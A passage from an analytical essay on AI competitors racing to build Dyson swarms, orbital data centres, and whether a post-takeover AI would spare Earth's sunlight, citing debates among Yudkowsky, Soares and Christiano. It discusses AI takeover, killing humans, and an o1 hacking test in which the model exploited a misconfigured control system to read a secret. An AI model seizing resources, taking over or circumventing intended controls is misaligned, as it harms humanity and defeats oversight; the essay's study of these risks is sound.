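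The racer would build a larger swarm before launching if its launches were more ambitious or its industry grew faster. If the swarm doubles in two weeks, waiting for one more doubling delays the launch by only two weeks, so the racer does best to stop building when more of the swarm is complete. The table gives the share of the swarm that the racer would build before launching.

| What the racer wants to launch | Time a full swarm would need | Share built if it doubles every 8 months | Share built if it doubles every 2 weeks |
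|---|---|---|---|
| Two probes to each galaxy, 30-gram payload | 6 hours | 0.07% | 1.2% |
| Ten times as many probes | 2.5 days | 0.7% | 12% |
| A hundred times as many probes | 25 days | 7% | all of it |
| Two probes to each galaxy, 500-tonne payload | 11,400 years | all of it | all of it |

If the swarm returned no heat to Earth, losing 7% of its sunlight would cool the planet by about 5 kelvin, and losing 12% would cool it by about 9 kelvin. Whether racers leave before causing that much cooling depends mainly on how much launching they think they need. If two light probes to each galaxy are enough, launching them would hardly affect Earth. If rivals see each extra probe as another chance to win, or if the smallest workable payload weighs hundreds of tonnes, they have a reason to use all of the Sun's output. Nobody can know whether the payload needs to be 30 grams or 500 tonnes until somebody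 builds a machine that copies itself.

Armstrong and Sandberg expect that some groups would launch probes just to escape a dominant group. They would need only a few probes and would want to leave as early as possible, perhaps with a tiny swarm. The dominant group might then send "police probes" across most of the universe to get there first, even if it had no use for the galaxies. It might also do so because it feared that another civilization would take them. It would want to cover every target and would struggle to decide how many probes were enough.

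Launching the probes would take little of the industry's energy, so most of the industry could serve other purposes. Armstrong and Sandberg picture a civilization that spends nearly all its energy on its own amusement and can still power the launches many times over with what is left. Its members would build most of their collectors to run computers, defend their property or entertain themselves, and they would have the same reasons to build more after the last probe had left. Capturing 0.1% of the Sun's output and using a tenth of that would give humanity over a billion times as much energy as it consumes now, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. One competitor might be satisfied with that, but a rival could double that amount in eight months. If the racers leave when the swarm is 0.07% complete and the owners who stay behind keep doubling it at that rate, it would cut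 off Earth's light in only seven years.

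## Whether moving industry into space relieves demand on Earth

Noah Smith proposes developing space faster so that humans and AIs compete less for the same resources. His proposal assumes *displacement*, in which industry in space replaces industry that would otherwise have operated on Earth. The alternative is *addition*, in which Earth keeps all the industry it would have had anyway. Addition can even increase the burden on Earth, because the first factories in space need parts, fuel and launches from Earth.

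Whether industry in space replaces industry on Earth or adds to it depends partly on cost. If building in space becomes cheaper than building on the ground, firms will put new plants there. They will close an old plant only if the full cost of doing the work in space falls below the cost of keeping that plant running, which is a lower threshold because they have already paid to build it. The result also depends on demand. If customers want a fixed amount, each unit made in space replaces one made on Earth, but if they want as much as they can get, plants on Earth may stay as busy as before.

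Computing is the first large industry that firms are seriously trying to move into orbit, so we can use it to estimate both effects roughly. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) includes a scenario in which 1,095 flights of SpaceX's Starship carry about 4 gigawatts of computing, or 3.65 megawatts per flight. Each flight burns about 4,500 tonnes of propellant. A little over a fifth of that is methane, which releases about 13.6 gigawatt-hours of heat, while the satellites on board use 160 gigawatt-hours over a five-year life. The fuel taken from Earth therefore contains about 8.5% as much energy as the satellites consume.

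The next table applies this figure to an imaginary world that starts with 100 gigawatts of computing on the ground. In the displacement case, customers want only 100 gigawatts in total, and 40 of them move to orbit. In the addition case, customers buy all the computing they can get, so all 100 gigawatts on the ground stay in use and firms build another 200 in orbit.

| | At the start | Displacement | Addition |
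|---|---|---|---|
| Computing on the ground | 100 GW | 60 GW | 100 GW |
| Computing in orbit | 0 | 40 GW | 200 GW |
| Launch fuel, averaged over the year | 0 | 3.4 GW | 17 GW |
| Total demand on Earth | 100 GW | 63.4 GW | 117 GW |

Two-thirds of all computing is in orbit in the addition case, compared with 40% in the displacement case, but Earth is worse off in the addition case. The share of an industry that is in space is therefore a poor measure of how much relief Earth gets.

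On these figures, Earth uses less energy than it otherwise would if 100 gigawatts of computing in orbit prevent at least 8.5 gigawatts from being built on the ground. That looks easy to achieve, although the example leaves out the energy for making rockets, satellites and chips. But if demand keeps growing, the burden on the ground could still rise every year, even if orbital computing prevents a lot of construction.

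### The launch price at which orbit pays

A satellite in a dawn-dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, so it is almost always in sunlight. Forethought estimates that a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as it would at a good site on the ground. An off-grid site on the ground also needs batteries or gas turbines for nights and bad weather. The cheapest off-grid supply in the analysis costs $5,590 per kilowatt of continuous power.

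Supplying the same kilowatt in orbit requires $1,198 of solar hardware weighing 17.56 kilograms. At the present launch price of roughly $1,500 per kilogram, the hardware and launch together cost about $27,500, nearly five times the cost on the ground. At $250 per kilogram, the orbital and ground costs would be equal.

Launch prices have to fall further before a whole orbital data centre makes financial sense, since the rocket must also lift computers and radiators. These are Forethought's cost estimates for a one-gigawatt data centre over five years. Each includes $25.6 billion for computing hardware, and the two cheaper orbital cases also assume that engineers make the equipment lighter.

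| Location | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| Ground, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| Ground, with its own solar panels and gas turbines | $36.8 billion |
| Orbit, at $250 per kilogram | $48.2 billion |
| Orbit, at $100 per kilogram | $35.0 billion |
| Orbit, at $50 per kilogram | $30.3 billion |

At $100 per kilogram, orbit is 5% cheaper than the best option on the ground. That saving might attract new construction, but hardly anyone would abandon a working site for it.

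Starship's launch cost could fall to about $93 per kilogram if each of its two stages flew ten times. By early 2026 SpaceX had reflown one booster but had neither caught nor reflown an upper stage. Forethought expects orbital data centres to become competitive within three to five years if development stays on track, and thinks they could make up much of new data-centre construction in the 2030s. One commenter on Forethought's podcast called this far too optimistic and put the chance of $100 per kilogram or daily Starship launches by 2032 below 5%.

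Other estimates are also less favourable. According to Space4Peace's *Why the economics of orbital AI are so brutal*, the space engineer Andrew McCalip calculated that a gigawatt in orbit might cost $42.4 billion, almost three times as much as on the ground. That implies a ground cost of around $15 billion, which is less than Forethought allows for the computing hardware alone, so the two comparisons cannot cover the same items. Google suggests that large orbital data centres become worth considering when launch costs fall below $200 per kilogram. Harper (2026) argues in *The $200/kg Threshold* that at this price launch only stops being the deciding cost, and the costs of power, cooling and communications start to matter.

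A satellite has to cool itself by radiating heat, because the vacuum around it carries none away. According to Forethought, a panel at 40°C sheds 866 watts per square metre, so getting rid of a gigawatt takes more than a square kilometre of radiator. The panels could still be light enough to make up only 2–5% of total cost, but nobody has flown radiators this good at that scale. The consultancy BCG regards cooling and repairs in orbit as the main bottlenecks.

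Repairs may be the harder of those two problems. A technician on the ground can replace a failed chip in minutes, but a chip that fails in orbit is never replaced, and the panels and radiators that served it go to waste. If 9% of the chips fail each year, 38% will have failed after five years. Links between satellites are also far too slow for training the largest AI models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Orbit is better suited to running finished models, so at least at first, training would stay on the ground and only some of the computing would move to space.

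A computer in orbit would be hard for a thief to reach but easy for an enemy to see and shoot down. For now, attacks are discouraged because an anti-satellite weapon costs tens of millions of dollars while a satellite costs only a few million, and because the debris threatens the attacker's own spacecraft. This would do little to deter an attacker with no spacecraft, who could scatter debris through an orbit and disable many data centres at once.

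### Plans for a million satellites

There is still almost no computing in orbit. In May 2026, Forethought counted 12 working satellites in China's Three-Body Computing Constellation, which had run one of Alibaba's language models, and described a 60-kilogram test satellite carrying one Nvidia chip from the startup Starcloud. Even if each of these 13 satellites drew 10 kilowatts, the total would be only 130 kilowatts. Forethought also cites forecasts of about 100 gigawatts of new data centres on Earth by 2030 and says that demand may more than double by then. Together these imply somewhat under 100 gigawatts on the ground in 2026, so orbit had roughly a millionth of the total.

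The plans are much larger. The next table adds later news to a list from *To ODC or not to ODC* (Christensen and Shi, 2026), written for the Secure World Foundation, which studies how to keep space usable. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the radio frequencies of American satellites.

| Company | Satellites planned | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (United States) | 1,000,000 | FCC approved the plan on 25 November |
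| Starcloud (United States) | 88,000 | Applied to the FCC |
| Blue Origin (United States) | 51,600 | Applied to the FCC |
| Cowboy Space (United States) | 20,000 | Applied to the FCC |
| ADA Space and Zhejiang Lab (China) | 2,800 | 12 satellites working by May |
| Google and Planet (United States) | 81 in the reference design | Prototypes due in 2027 |

These numbers are ambitions, and experts consulted by S&P Global (2026) cautioned that companies may not launch what they have filed for. ABI Research's *Number of Active Data Centers in Space* (2026) forecasts at most 18,600 orbital data-centre satellites from all companies by 2035, with a combined 1.54 gigawatts. SpaceX's licence alone requires 100,000 working satellites by November 2035. Elon Musk, quoted in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), has talked of adding 100 gigawatts a year by launching a million tonnes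 of satellites. His calculation assumes 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne, about four times what Forethought's scenario implies if each flight lifts 150 tonnes.

The companies describe computing in space more as an addition to industry on Earth than as a replacement for it. SpaceX told the FCC in its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) that it wants to meet "surging demand" for AI computing, and Christensen and Shi quote Blue Origin calling that demand "insatiable". Companies applying for a licence have a strong incentive to describe demand this way, so their filings are weak evidence of how much computing customers would buy.

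Whether orbital data centres add to those on Earth or displace them depends largely on which input runs short first. Many American projects wait up to five years for a grid connection, and local opposition had blocked or delayed projects worth $98 billion by mid-2025. If electricity and permits are scarcest, orbit adds capacity by running chips that could not otherwise run. If chip factories are the limit, every chip sent to orbit is one fewer on the ground. Forethought expects chips to become a tighter limit than rockets, so orbital data centres could well relieve demand on Earth for some years, though the relief would shrink as chipmakers expanded.

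### The first crowded commons

The satellites need orbits, and the useful ones lie close to Earth. SpaceX's licence covers altitudes of about 500 to 1,000 kilometres. S&P Global put the number of satellites in all orbits at about 17,000 in July 2026, up from 700 at the turn of the century. Adding a million would increase that number nearly sixtyfold. Nobody owns these orbits, and a company that fills one gets all the revenue while everyone who flies there shares the risk of collision.

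SpaceX has managed the risk well so far. Its Starlink internet satellites make over 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres a year, or 35 to 40 each, and Forethought knows of no confirmed loss to debris. At the same rate per satellite, a million satellites would make more than one manoeuvre a second between them. The rate would probably be higher, because the number of pairs of satellites that could collide grows with the square of the number of satellites.

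Current safety limits apply to one satellite at a time, and Christensen and Shi warn that small risks add up in a constellation this large. If the operator disposes of 99% of a million satellites, 10,000 dead ones remain. If each satellite has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision, we should expect a thousand collisions, and any of them could start the kind of cascade that threatens a Dyson swarm. The satellites would work for only five years, so the operator would have to keep replacing the whole fleet and accepting these risks again.

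Burning up old satellites keeps orbits clear but pollutes the upper atmosphere. Replacing a million satellites every five years would mean 200,000 re-entries a year. The satellites' aluminium turns into aluminium oxide, which may damage the ozone layer or alter winds and temperatures there, though scientists don't yet know how serious this would be. Forethought estimates that 100 gigawatts of orbital computing would deposit 30 to 70 times as much as the satellite fleets companies had previously planned. Operators could park dead satellites in a higher orbit instead, but that uses fuel and only postpones the debris problem.

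Astronomers expect planned satellite constellations to block part of their view of the sky. *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (Szondy, 2026) reports that each satellite would be 70 to 75 metres across. A peer-reviewed analysis by the European Southern Observatory (ESO), led by its astronomer Olivier Hainaut, found that the planned constellations would make it harder to observe distant galaxies, some Earth-like planets and asteroids that might hit Earth. Companies are making individual satellites dimmer, but ESO says this would not solve the problem because too many streaks would still cross the images.

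#### What the rules cover

According to GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026), the FCC normally requires satellites in this part of space to re-enter within five years of finishing their missions. It accepted SpaceX's debris plan for the two altitude bands below 600 kilometres. SpaceX must submit a final plan before using the other four bands, which start at 686 kilometres. It must also report twice a year on re-entries and on how often it acted to avoid close approaches.

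The FCC's main job is to stop radio users from interfering with one another. Marcia Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, reports that the FCC treated effects on astronomy and the environment as outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society objected that no other licensing agency can consider the harm to optical and infrared astronomy. Orbital data centres also send most of their data by laser rather than radio. Christensen and Shi point out that rules for sharing radio frequencies may do little about physical crowding in orbit.

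The FCC's caution has varied. In January 2026 it allowed SpaceX another 7,500 second-generation Starlink satellites, bringing the total to 15,000, but postponed a decision on the rest of the request, partly because the design was still largely unproven in orbit, according to Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites*. Ten months later it approved a million data-centre satellites before SpaceX had launched the first one. Between the two decisions, it adopted a reform that speeds up licensing but requires operators to share tracking data, as Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

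The FCC's deployment deadlines may even encourage crowding. To keep its licence, SpaceX must have one satellite working by November 2033, half the fleet by 2038 and all of it by 2040. The FCC sets such deadlines to stop companies from holding unused frequencies that others want. But an operator that pauses to study the effect on the atmosphere risks missing a deadline and losing its licence.

An American licence also affects other countries. The first of the new satellites would fly just below Canadian ones, according to *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly* (Boucher, 2026). ESO has called for international bodies to assess such projects, a task that existing space treaties leave largely to national governments.

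### From firms to independent competitors

SpaceX is a poor model of an independent digital competitor. It answers to courts and shareholders, buys chips from factories on Earth and needs paying customers. The US government can also limit its flights. When Forethought wrote, site approvals capped Starship at 145 launches a year, enough for perhaps half a gigawatt of computing. A substantial orbital industry would need at least 35 times as many launches. Forethought's forecast also assumes no transformative AI (AI that remakes the economy), so it excludes the digital minds whose behaviour concerns us most.

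The case does show that early incentives lead firms to start with the orbits closest to Earth, which are the cheapest to reach and the quickest to use, and to apply for far more room than they can fill soon. Relieving demand on Earth also gives them no reason to stop. SpaceX described its million satellites as a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", according to an FCC notice (2026). Such a civilization would use the full power of its star, as a complete Dyson swarm would.

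Digital competitors would have even less reason to stop expanding. Human customers may eventually have all the computing they want, but a competitor that fears being outgrown needs more whenever its rivals have more. Unless a limit bound all of them, industry in space would mostly add to industry on Earth rather than replace it.

The owners of space industry could also come to depend less on Earth. SpaceX has mentioned recycling satellites in orbit, and a later industry might make its chips from asteroids and stop using launches. That would end the industry's fuel use, soot and factory work on Earth. It would also remove one reason for the owners to care what happens here, since a company that buys its chips on Earth needs the power stations, ports and workers that supply them.

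## What sparing Earth would cost the competitors

Owners who bought nothing from Earth might still leave it alone if that cost them almost nothing. The cheapest thing they could leave is sunlight. To find Earth's share, divide the area of its disc by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

Here r is Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres) and d is its distance from the Sun (149.6 million kilometres). A competitor that took all the Sun's light except what reaches Earth would give up one part in 2.2 billion.

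Collectors closer to the Sun would have to turn edge-on whenever they passed in front of Earth. Their owners could avoid this by keeping the whole belt that Earth sweeps out in a year permanently clear. The belt is 2r wide and 2πd long, where r is Earth's radius and d is its distance from the Sun, so it covers r/d, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵, of a sphere of radius d around the Sun. Keeping it clear would mean giving up about 94,000 times as much sunlight as Earth receives, but still less than 0.005 percent of the Sun's output.

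The next table shows how much power several versions of the homeland would need. The first row comes from Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, which puts the needs of eight billion human bodies at 800 gigawatts, with nothing for farms, forests or weather. The last column converts each version's share into dollars out of $170 billion, the fortune in Yudkowsky's comparison.

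| What the competitors leave | Share of the Sun's light | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Power for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | less than a tenth of a cent |
| The light that falls on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | $77 |
| A disc as wide as the Moon's orbit | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | $280,000 |
| A disc reaching 1.5 million km from Earth, roughly the limit for its satellites | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | $4.3 million |
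| The belt that Earth sweeps out | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | $7.2 million |
| 0.01% of everything | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | $17 million |

These figures treat the Sun as a point, so some of them are too low. The Sun is 1.4 million kilometres wide, and at Mercury's distance the light heading for Earth fills a beam about 860,000 kilometres across. Most of the light that crosses that area misses Earth. If a swarm at Mercury's distance left a gap this wide, it would lose 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ of its light, about 30,000 times what Earth receives, unless collectors farther out caught the light that misses Earth. If it kept a whole belt of this width permanently clear, it would lose 0.7%.

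To keep Earth habitable, the swarm's owners would have to limit the waste heat reaching the planet as well as let sunlight through. If a complete swarm radiated two-thirds of its power evenly in all directions, an Earth that still received full sunlight would become about 39 kelvin hotter. The owners would have to point their radiators away from Earth's orbital plane, which need not use much energy but would restrict how they could build.

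### Rock, and the price to a poor competitor

A competitor that spares Earth gives up a much larger share of the solar system's planetary matter than of its sunlight. Earth holds 51% of the mass of the four rocky planets, so leaving it whole means giving up about half of the rock and metal in the inner solar system. Earth holds only 0.22% of the mass of all eight planets, because Jupiter and Saturn account for most of the total, largely as hydrogen and helium. That smaller share is still five million times Earth's share of the sunlight.

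On the other hand, pulling Earth apart against its own gravity would take at least 2.2 × 10³² joules, about a week of the Sun's entire output. Mercury would take little more than an hour of that output. Per kilogram, removing Earth's material takes roughly seven times as much energy as removing Mercury's. Since Mercury alone can supply the material for a Dyson swarm, a competitor would need Earth's rock only for even larger projects.

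These figures all assume a competitor that already has the rest of the solar system. One that is just starting out would give up proportionally much more by sparing Earth. When a swarm collects only as much light as falls on Earth, taking Earth's light too would double its supply. After the swarm has doubled in size ten times, Earth's light would add just 0.1%.

The energy stored in living things loses its value in the same way. Nate Soares recalls in *But why would the AI kill us* that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as it receives from the sun in a day, though he had not checked the figure for years. If he is right, the whole biosphere could power human civilization at its present rate of energy use for about 240 years. A complete swarm would collect that much energy in 0.4 milliseconds. Competitors that still have few resources have the most to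 gain from Earth, so they are the greatest danger to humans.

### Why a low price does not secure a gift

The rich man in Yudkowsky's comparison is the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault, who does not send $77 to everyone who would like it. Even a generous Arnault could afford only about two billion of the far more numerous things he might buy at that price, so he would need a reason to spend $77 on any particular stranger. In the same way, an AI would need a reason to leave a gap in its swarm to let sunlight reach Earth. If it had one, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, since it could keep everyone alive on a tiny part of the sunlight that already falls here.

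Humans might hope to buy their sunlight instead. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Working alone, the more productive country needs 26 hours to make them and the other needs 50. If the first makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 hot dogs, it needs only 25 hours and the other needs only 45.

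This result compares trading with not trading, and it assumes that both countries and their workers go on existing. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but many were no longer worth the cost of feeding. The result also leaves out the possibility of taking the weaker country's land. Suppose people use Earth's sunlight to make goods worth $1 billion a year to a competitor that could use the same sunlight to make goods worth $100 billion. The competitor would gain by trading with humans, but it would gain much more by replacing them.

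The argument also depends on at least one AI wanting all the light. An AI might be content with a few gigawatts, just as some people stop working once they have a million dollars. Yudkowsky replies that the companies building AIs would not be content with that. If an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would call that a failure and build another. He adds that even a lazy AI might find it easiest to create an energetic successor to do its work.

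He also thinks that training AIs on hard problems makes them persistent. In one hacking test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a badly configured control system, used it to start a new copy of the program with a command to print the secret, and read the secret in the log. This is good evidence that training can produce systems that find routes their makers did not intend, but weak evidence about whether they would want unlimited energy. The point about companies is stronger, because one competitor that never stops building is enough to take the sunlight.

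### Slight care and strange bargains

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us*. He thought an AI takeover might well kill billions of people, but put the chance at more like 50% than 99%. He estimated that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, so even a very weak preference for or against keeping humans alive would decide whether it killed them.

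A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano points out that people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. If an AI forms its preferences as messily as people do, it may well care a little about the civilization that created it.

This directly answers the Arnault comparison. Yudkowsky accepts that Arnault would pay if he wanted to, and Christiano thinks that a mind with many wants is likely to want to spare humans, at least faintly. But Christiano also allows that an AI might dislike humans, or want to turn Earth in particular into a giant data centre. Because an AI would give up so little by sparing Earth, those preferences would be decisive too.

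Soares agrees that an AI might care slightly about something like humans, but doubts that this would save us. People who protect nature might redesign it, if they could, so that wild animals no longer suffered. An AI that was fond of humans might similarly replace us with something it liked better. Another commenter argued that this problem gets worse as AIs become more capable, because they are more likely to find something that satisfies their preferences better than living humans do.

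Humans might also be able to bargain with an AI that has already beaten them. Christiano suggests that if humans keep control in some possible futures, they could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have won, and reward those that treat people kindly. An AI that has really taken over could not be certain that it was outside such a simulation. If it sees a one-in-a-million chance of being inside one, and expects a reward worth 0.1% of everything it hopes to gain, the offer is worth one part in a billion of that total. This is about twice what the AI would give up by leaving Earth its sunlight, but less than it would give up by keeping a belt permanently clear.

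Soares finds such reasons for mercy fairly implausible but doesn't rule them out. He allows, for instance, that an AI might sell records of human brains to aliens. His essay was meant to explain why an AI completely indifferent to us would kill us, and Christiano's reply leaves much of that narrower argument unrefuted.

Shulman, commenting on the same essay, responded to its point that surviving humans might build a rival AI. He argued that running several superintelligent police officers for every human would take little energy compared with what a human body uses. If he is right, a rich competitor could also easily spare the resources to guard against a rival.

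These probabilities are guesses, and people revise them. One commenter estimated a 50% chance that a hostile takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone. The commenter later said that both mass death and extinction now seemed notably less likely.

### What a month or a year is worth

Christiano thinks a swarm blocking the Sun is a less plausible threat than heat and pollution from rapid industrial growth. Competitors could avoid ruining the climate by growing more carefully, which he guesses would delay them by closer to a month than a year.

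We can check this guess roughly. Suppose competitors stop expanding on Earth when their waste heat reaches 1% of the sunlight Earth receives, instead of continuing to 50%. They must then complete the remaining 5.6 doublings in space. If industry grows as quickly there as on Earth, they lose no time. If each doubling takes twice as long in space, they lose eleven weeks when industry on Earth doubles every two weeks, and nearly four years when it doubles every eight months. Christiano's guess of a month therefore depends on either very fast growth or an easy move into space.

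Leaving Earth its sunlight would by itself add only ten microseconds to the six hours that a complete swarm needs to power Armstrong and Sandberg's launches.

#### Without rivals

A competitor without rivals would lose very little by waiting. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how much of the universe we could ever reach as cosmic expansion carries galaxies away. A signal sent now at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies currently up to 16.5 billion light-years away. That limit shrinks by about one light-year a year, so roughly three of the 20 billion galaxies within it move out of reach annually. By waiting a year, the competitor would therefore lose about one part in five billion of what it could reach.

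| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 100 million years | 2% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |
| 10 billion years | 80% |

Ord concludes that a year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch, or the quality of what colonists later achieve, by even one part in five billion. Christiano's month of delay would lose a competitor a quarter of a galaxy on average. That is still vastly more than it would lose by giving up Earth's sunlight, so a competitor with such ambitions should worry much more about the delay. By Ord's figures, the stars within reach give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, and the light that falls on Earth is about four parts in 10³⁰ of this.

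#### With rivals

If each galaxy goes to whoever arrives first, a competitor that leaves a year after an otherwise identical rival loses every galaxy they both want. But few rivals would be identical. On a journey of a billion light-years at half the speed of light, a year's delay matters no more than a speed difference of about one part in a billion, according to Sandberg's formula.

| Distance to the target | Extra speed that makes up for leaving a year later |
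|---|---|
| 4.2 light-years (the nearest star) | 14% |
| 100,000 light-years | 1 part in 200,000 |
| 1 billion light-years | 1 part in 2 billion |

On the longest journeys, chance might matter more than either side's plans. Suppose each side sends one probe to every target, and random differences in speed and route give each side's arrival times a standard deviation of one year. The competitor that left a year late would still reach 24% of the targets first. With a standard deviation of ten years, it would reach 47% first, and with a hundred years, almost exactly half. A hundred years is only one part in ten million of a billion-year journey.

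Chance gives much less protection close to home, where competitors are still building up their industries. If industry doubles every eight months, a competitor that waits a month has 8% less equipment than its rival. If it doubles every two weeks, the rival has 4.5 times as much, and a competitor that could have had half the solar system may get less than a fifth. It might then lose the distant galaxies too, because the rival can use its extra resources to build faster probes. Saving a few days can therefore give one AI a much larger share, even though it does little for all the AIs together. This is why Christiano considers conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humans to die after a takeover. Soares worries less about this because he expects one AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly.

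Ord's low estimate of the loss from waiting therefore applies to a single owner, or to competitors who all wait together. Well-matched rivals with distant targets may lose a little more than that by delaying a year, or a great deal, depending on how much luck is involved. While they are still dividing the solar system, even a month's delay may mean a larger loss than any of them will accept for Earth's sake.

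Competitors would lose less by waiting if a rule made everyone wait. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), a proposal for policing distant colonies, suggests delaying the first launches until people have thought carefully about the rules. If all competitors complied, a century's delay would lose them about one part in 50 million of the reachable galaxies.

### One ten-thousandth for humans

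Competitors could also give humans much more than bare survival. Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing resources between humans and digital minds that get far more well-being from each unit of resources than we can.

| Share for humans | If we simply add up everyone's well-being | From an ordinary human point of view |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Far below the best outcome | The best outcome |
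| 0% | The best outcome | Disaster |
| 0.01% | 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps 90% as good as the best, or better |

Suppose humans and digital minds each have an even chance of getting everything. On average, each side would then get about half of what it wants. If they agree on the third option instead, digital minds get nearly everything they want and humans get most of what they want. Shulman and Bostrom add that the compromise protects against moral error, because people who feel sure that one side deserves everything could be wrong.

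A human share of one ten-thousandth of the Sun's output would be about 220,000 times the sunlight that Earth now receives. Divided among eight billion people, it comes to nearly five trillion watts each, about a quarter of what all of humanity uses today. People could not use this much power on Earth without boiling the oceans, so they would also need room in space.

Whether this is 90% as good as owning everything depends on how quickly people run out of uses for wealth. Suppose every tenfold increase in available power improves human life by the same amount. Starting from today's 20 trillion watts, 0.01% of the Sun's output would then bring 70% of the improvement that all of it would. With 0.01% of all the starlight within reach, the share would be 88%. For the 90% estimate to hold, the benefits of more power must level off somewhat faster than this.

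The agreement would also have to specify what the percentage applies to. Earth makes up 0.22% of the mass of the planets, so 0.01% of planetary material would be only a small part of Earth. Humans would have to give up some of their share of the light to keep the whole planet.

Baum and Owe (2022), in *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, propose dividing the cosmos by place instead. Humans and other existing life would keep Earth and its vicinity, and the rest would go to whatever produces the most moral value. If the vicinity extends 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, humans would have a quarter as much sunlight as under the 0.01% compromise and nothing around other stars, but they would keep their whole planet.

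### When a spared Earth is an unfair share

Even if Earth stayed safe and kept its sunlight, people there might object that others took everything else. A similar complaint arose in 2026 over the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the team moved its discussion of how to auction galaxies into an epilogue and a supplement, partly because it might put off policymakers in Washington.

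In the epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and may sell them. Those who were rich before advanced AI can buy up other people's galaxies, and their advantage becomes permanent. The poorest people are still very rich by 2026 standards, and the scenario presents the remaining inequality as a tolerable flaw in an otherwise wonderful future.

Critics answered that wealth on this scale buys much more than luxuries. Minds need energy to run, so someone with a thousand galaxies might live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The critics also warned that if people expect the distribution of wealth when AI arrives to be permanent, they will take reckless risks to be rich by then and resist safety measures that might slow them down.

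One proposed remedy is to forbid people from selling their shares. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Russia gave ordinary citizens vouchers for state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply, and within a decade a few owners controlled much of the economy. A ban on sales would prevent this but would also block some trades that benefit both sides.

Another idea is to allocate only the first thousand light-years now and leave each later shell to a future competition or vote. The first region contains roughly ten million stars, while Ord puts the number within reach at 10²¹ or more, so almost all of them would remain unallocated. A digital mind could cheat by making millions of copies of itself before each vote, unless the rules counted all the copies as one person. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* likewise recommends delaying decisions about space and making new global arrangements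 explicitly temporary.

The dispute is about inequality between humans, but the complaint is even stronger if digital competitors confine people to Earth. An equal split of the reachable galaxies would give every living person two and a half galaxies. People with nothing beyond Earth would be far poorer than the poorest people in the epilogue, and they could not grow rich later if every star except the Sun already had an owner.

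Digital minds could make their own fairness argument. If they need as little power as Shulman and Bostrom suggest, the sunlight falling on Earth could run about 26 million of them for every person alive. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that a basic income paid equally to every mind could be too small for a human to survive on. Humans might therefore be worse off with equal treatment than with deliberate privileges.

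A competitor that cared only slightly about humans might give up 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light for them. If people on Earth asked for a tenth of that light, which is 220 million times as much, slight care would no longer be enough.

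## Whether protections for Earth survive competition

Rules can restrain competitors who care nothing for humans, provided that breaking the rules costs more than it gains. Suppose some authority makes Earth, its sunlight and the space around it a *reserve*, a region that no competitor may use. A purely selfish competitor will obey as long as

p × F > Δ × V

Here V is the value of winning the race, and Δ is how much using the reserve would raise the competitor's chance of winning. F is how much the competitor would lose from the punishment, and p is the chance that somebody detects and punishes the violation.

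Suppose two competitors are evenly matched, and one could raise its chance of winning from 50% to 51% by using the reserve. The penalty for doing so equals half the prize's value. Since the gain is worth 1% of the prize, the chance of being caught and punished must be at least 2% to deter the competitor. Even a weak authority might manage that, but the required chance rises quickly if the reserve is more useful or the penalty is smaller.

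| Chance of winning if it obeys | Chance if it uses the reserve | Cost of punishment, as a share of the prize | Lowest chance of punishment that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 50% | 2% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 51% | 1% | 100% |
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 50% |

The competitor in the last row is losing badly, so the most the authority can threaten to take from it is its 2% chance of winning.

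Whether a rule protecting Earth would survive depends on whether taking Earth's light could change who wins the contest, not on how small a share of the Sun's light Earth receives. It is most likely to change the winner early on, when it could still put a small competitor eight months ahead on Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule, so the rule would be hardest to enforce when it was new.

The rule also gets harder to enforce as the number of competitors grows. If 100 competitors each have a 1% chance of breaking it, the chance that all of them comply is only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The same is true over a decade for ten competitors who each have a 1% chance of breaking it every year. For a 99% chance that all 100 comply, each must have only about a 0.01% chance of breaking it.

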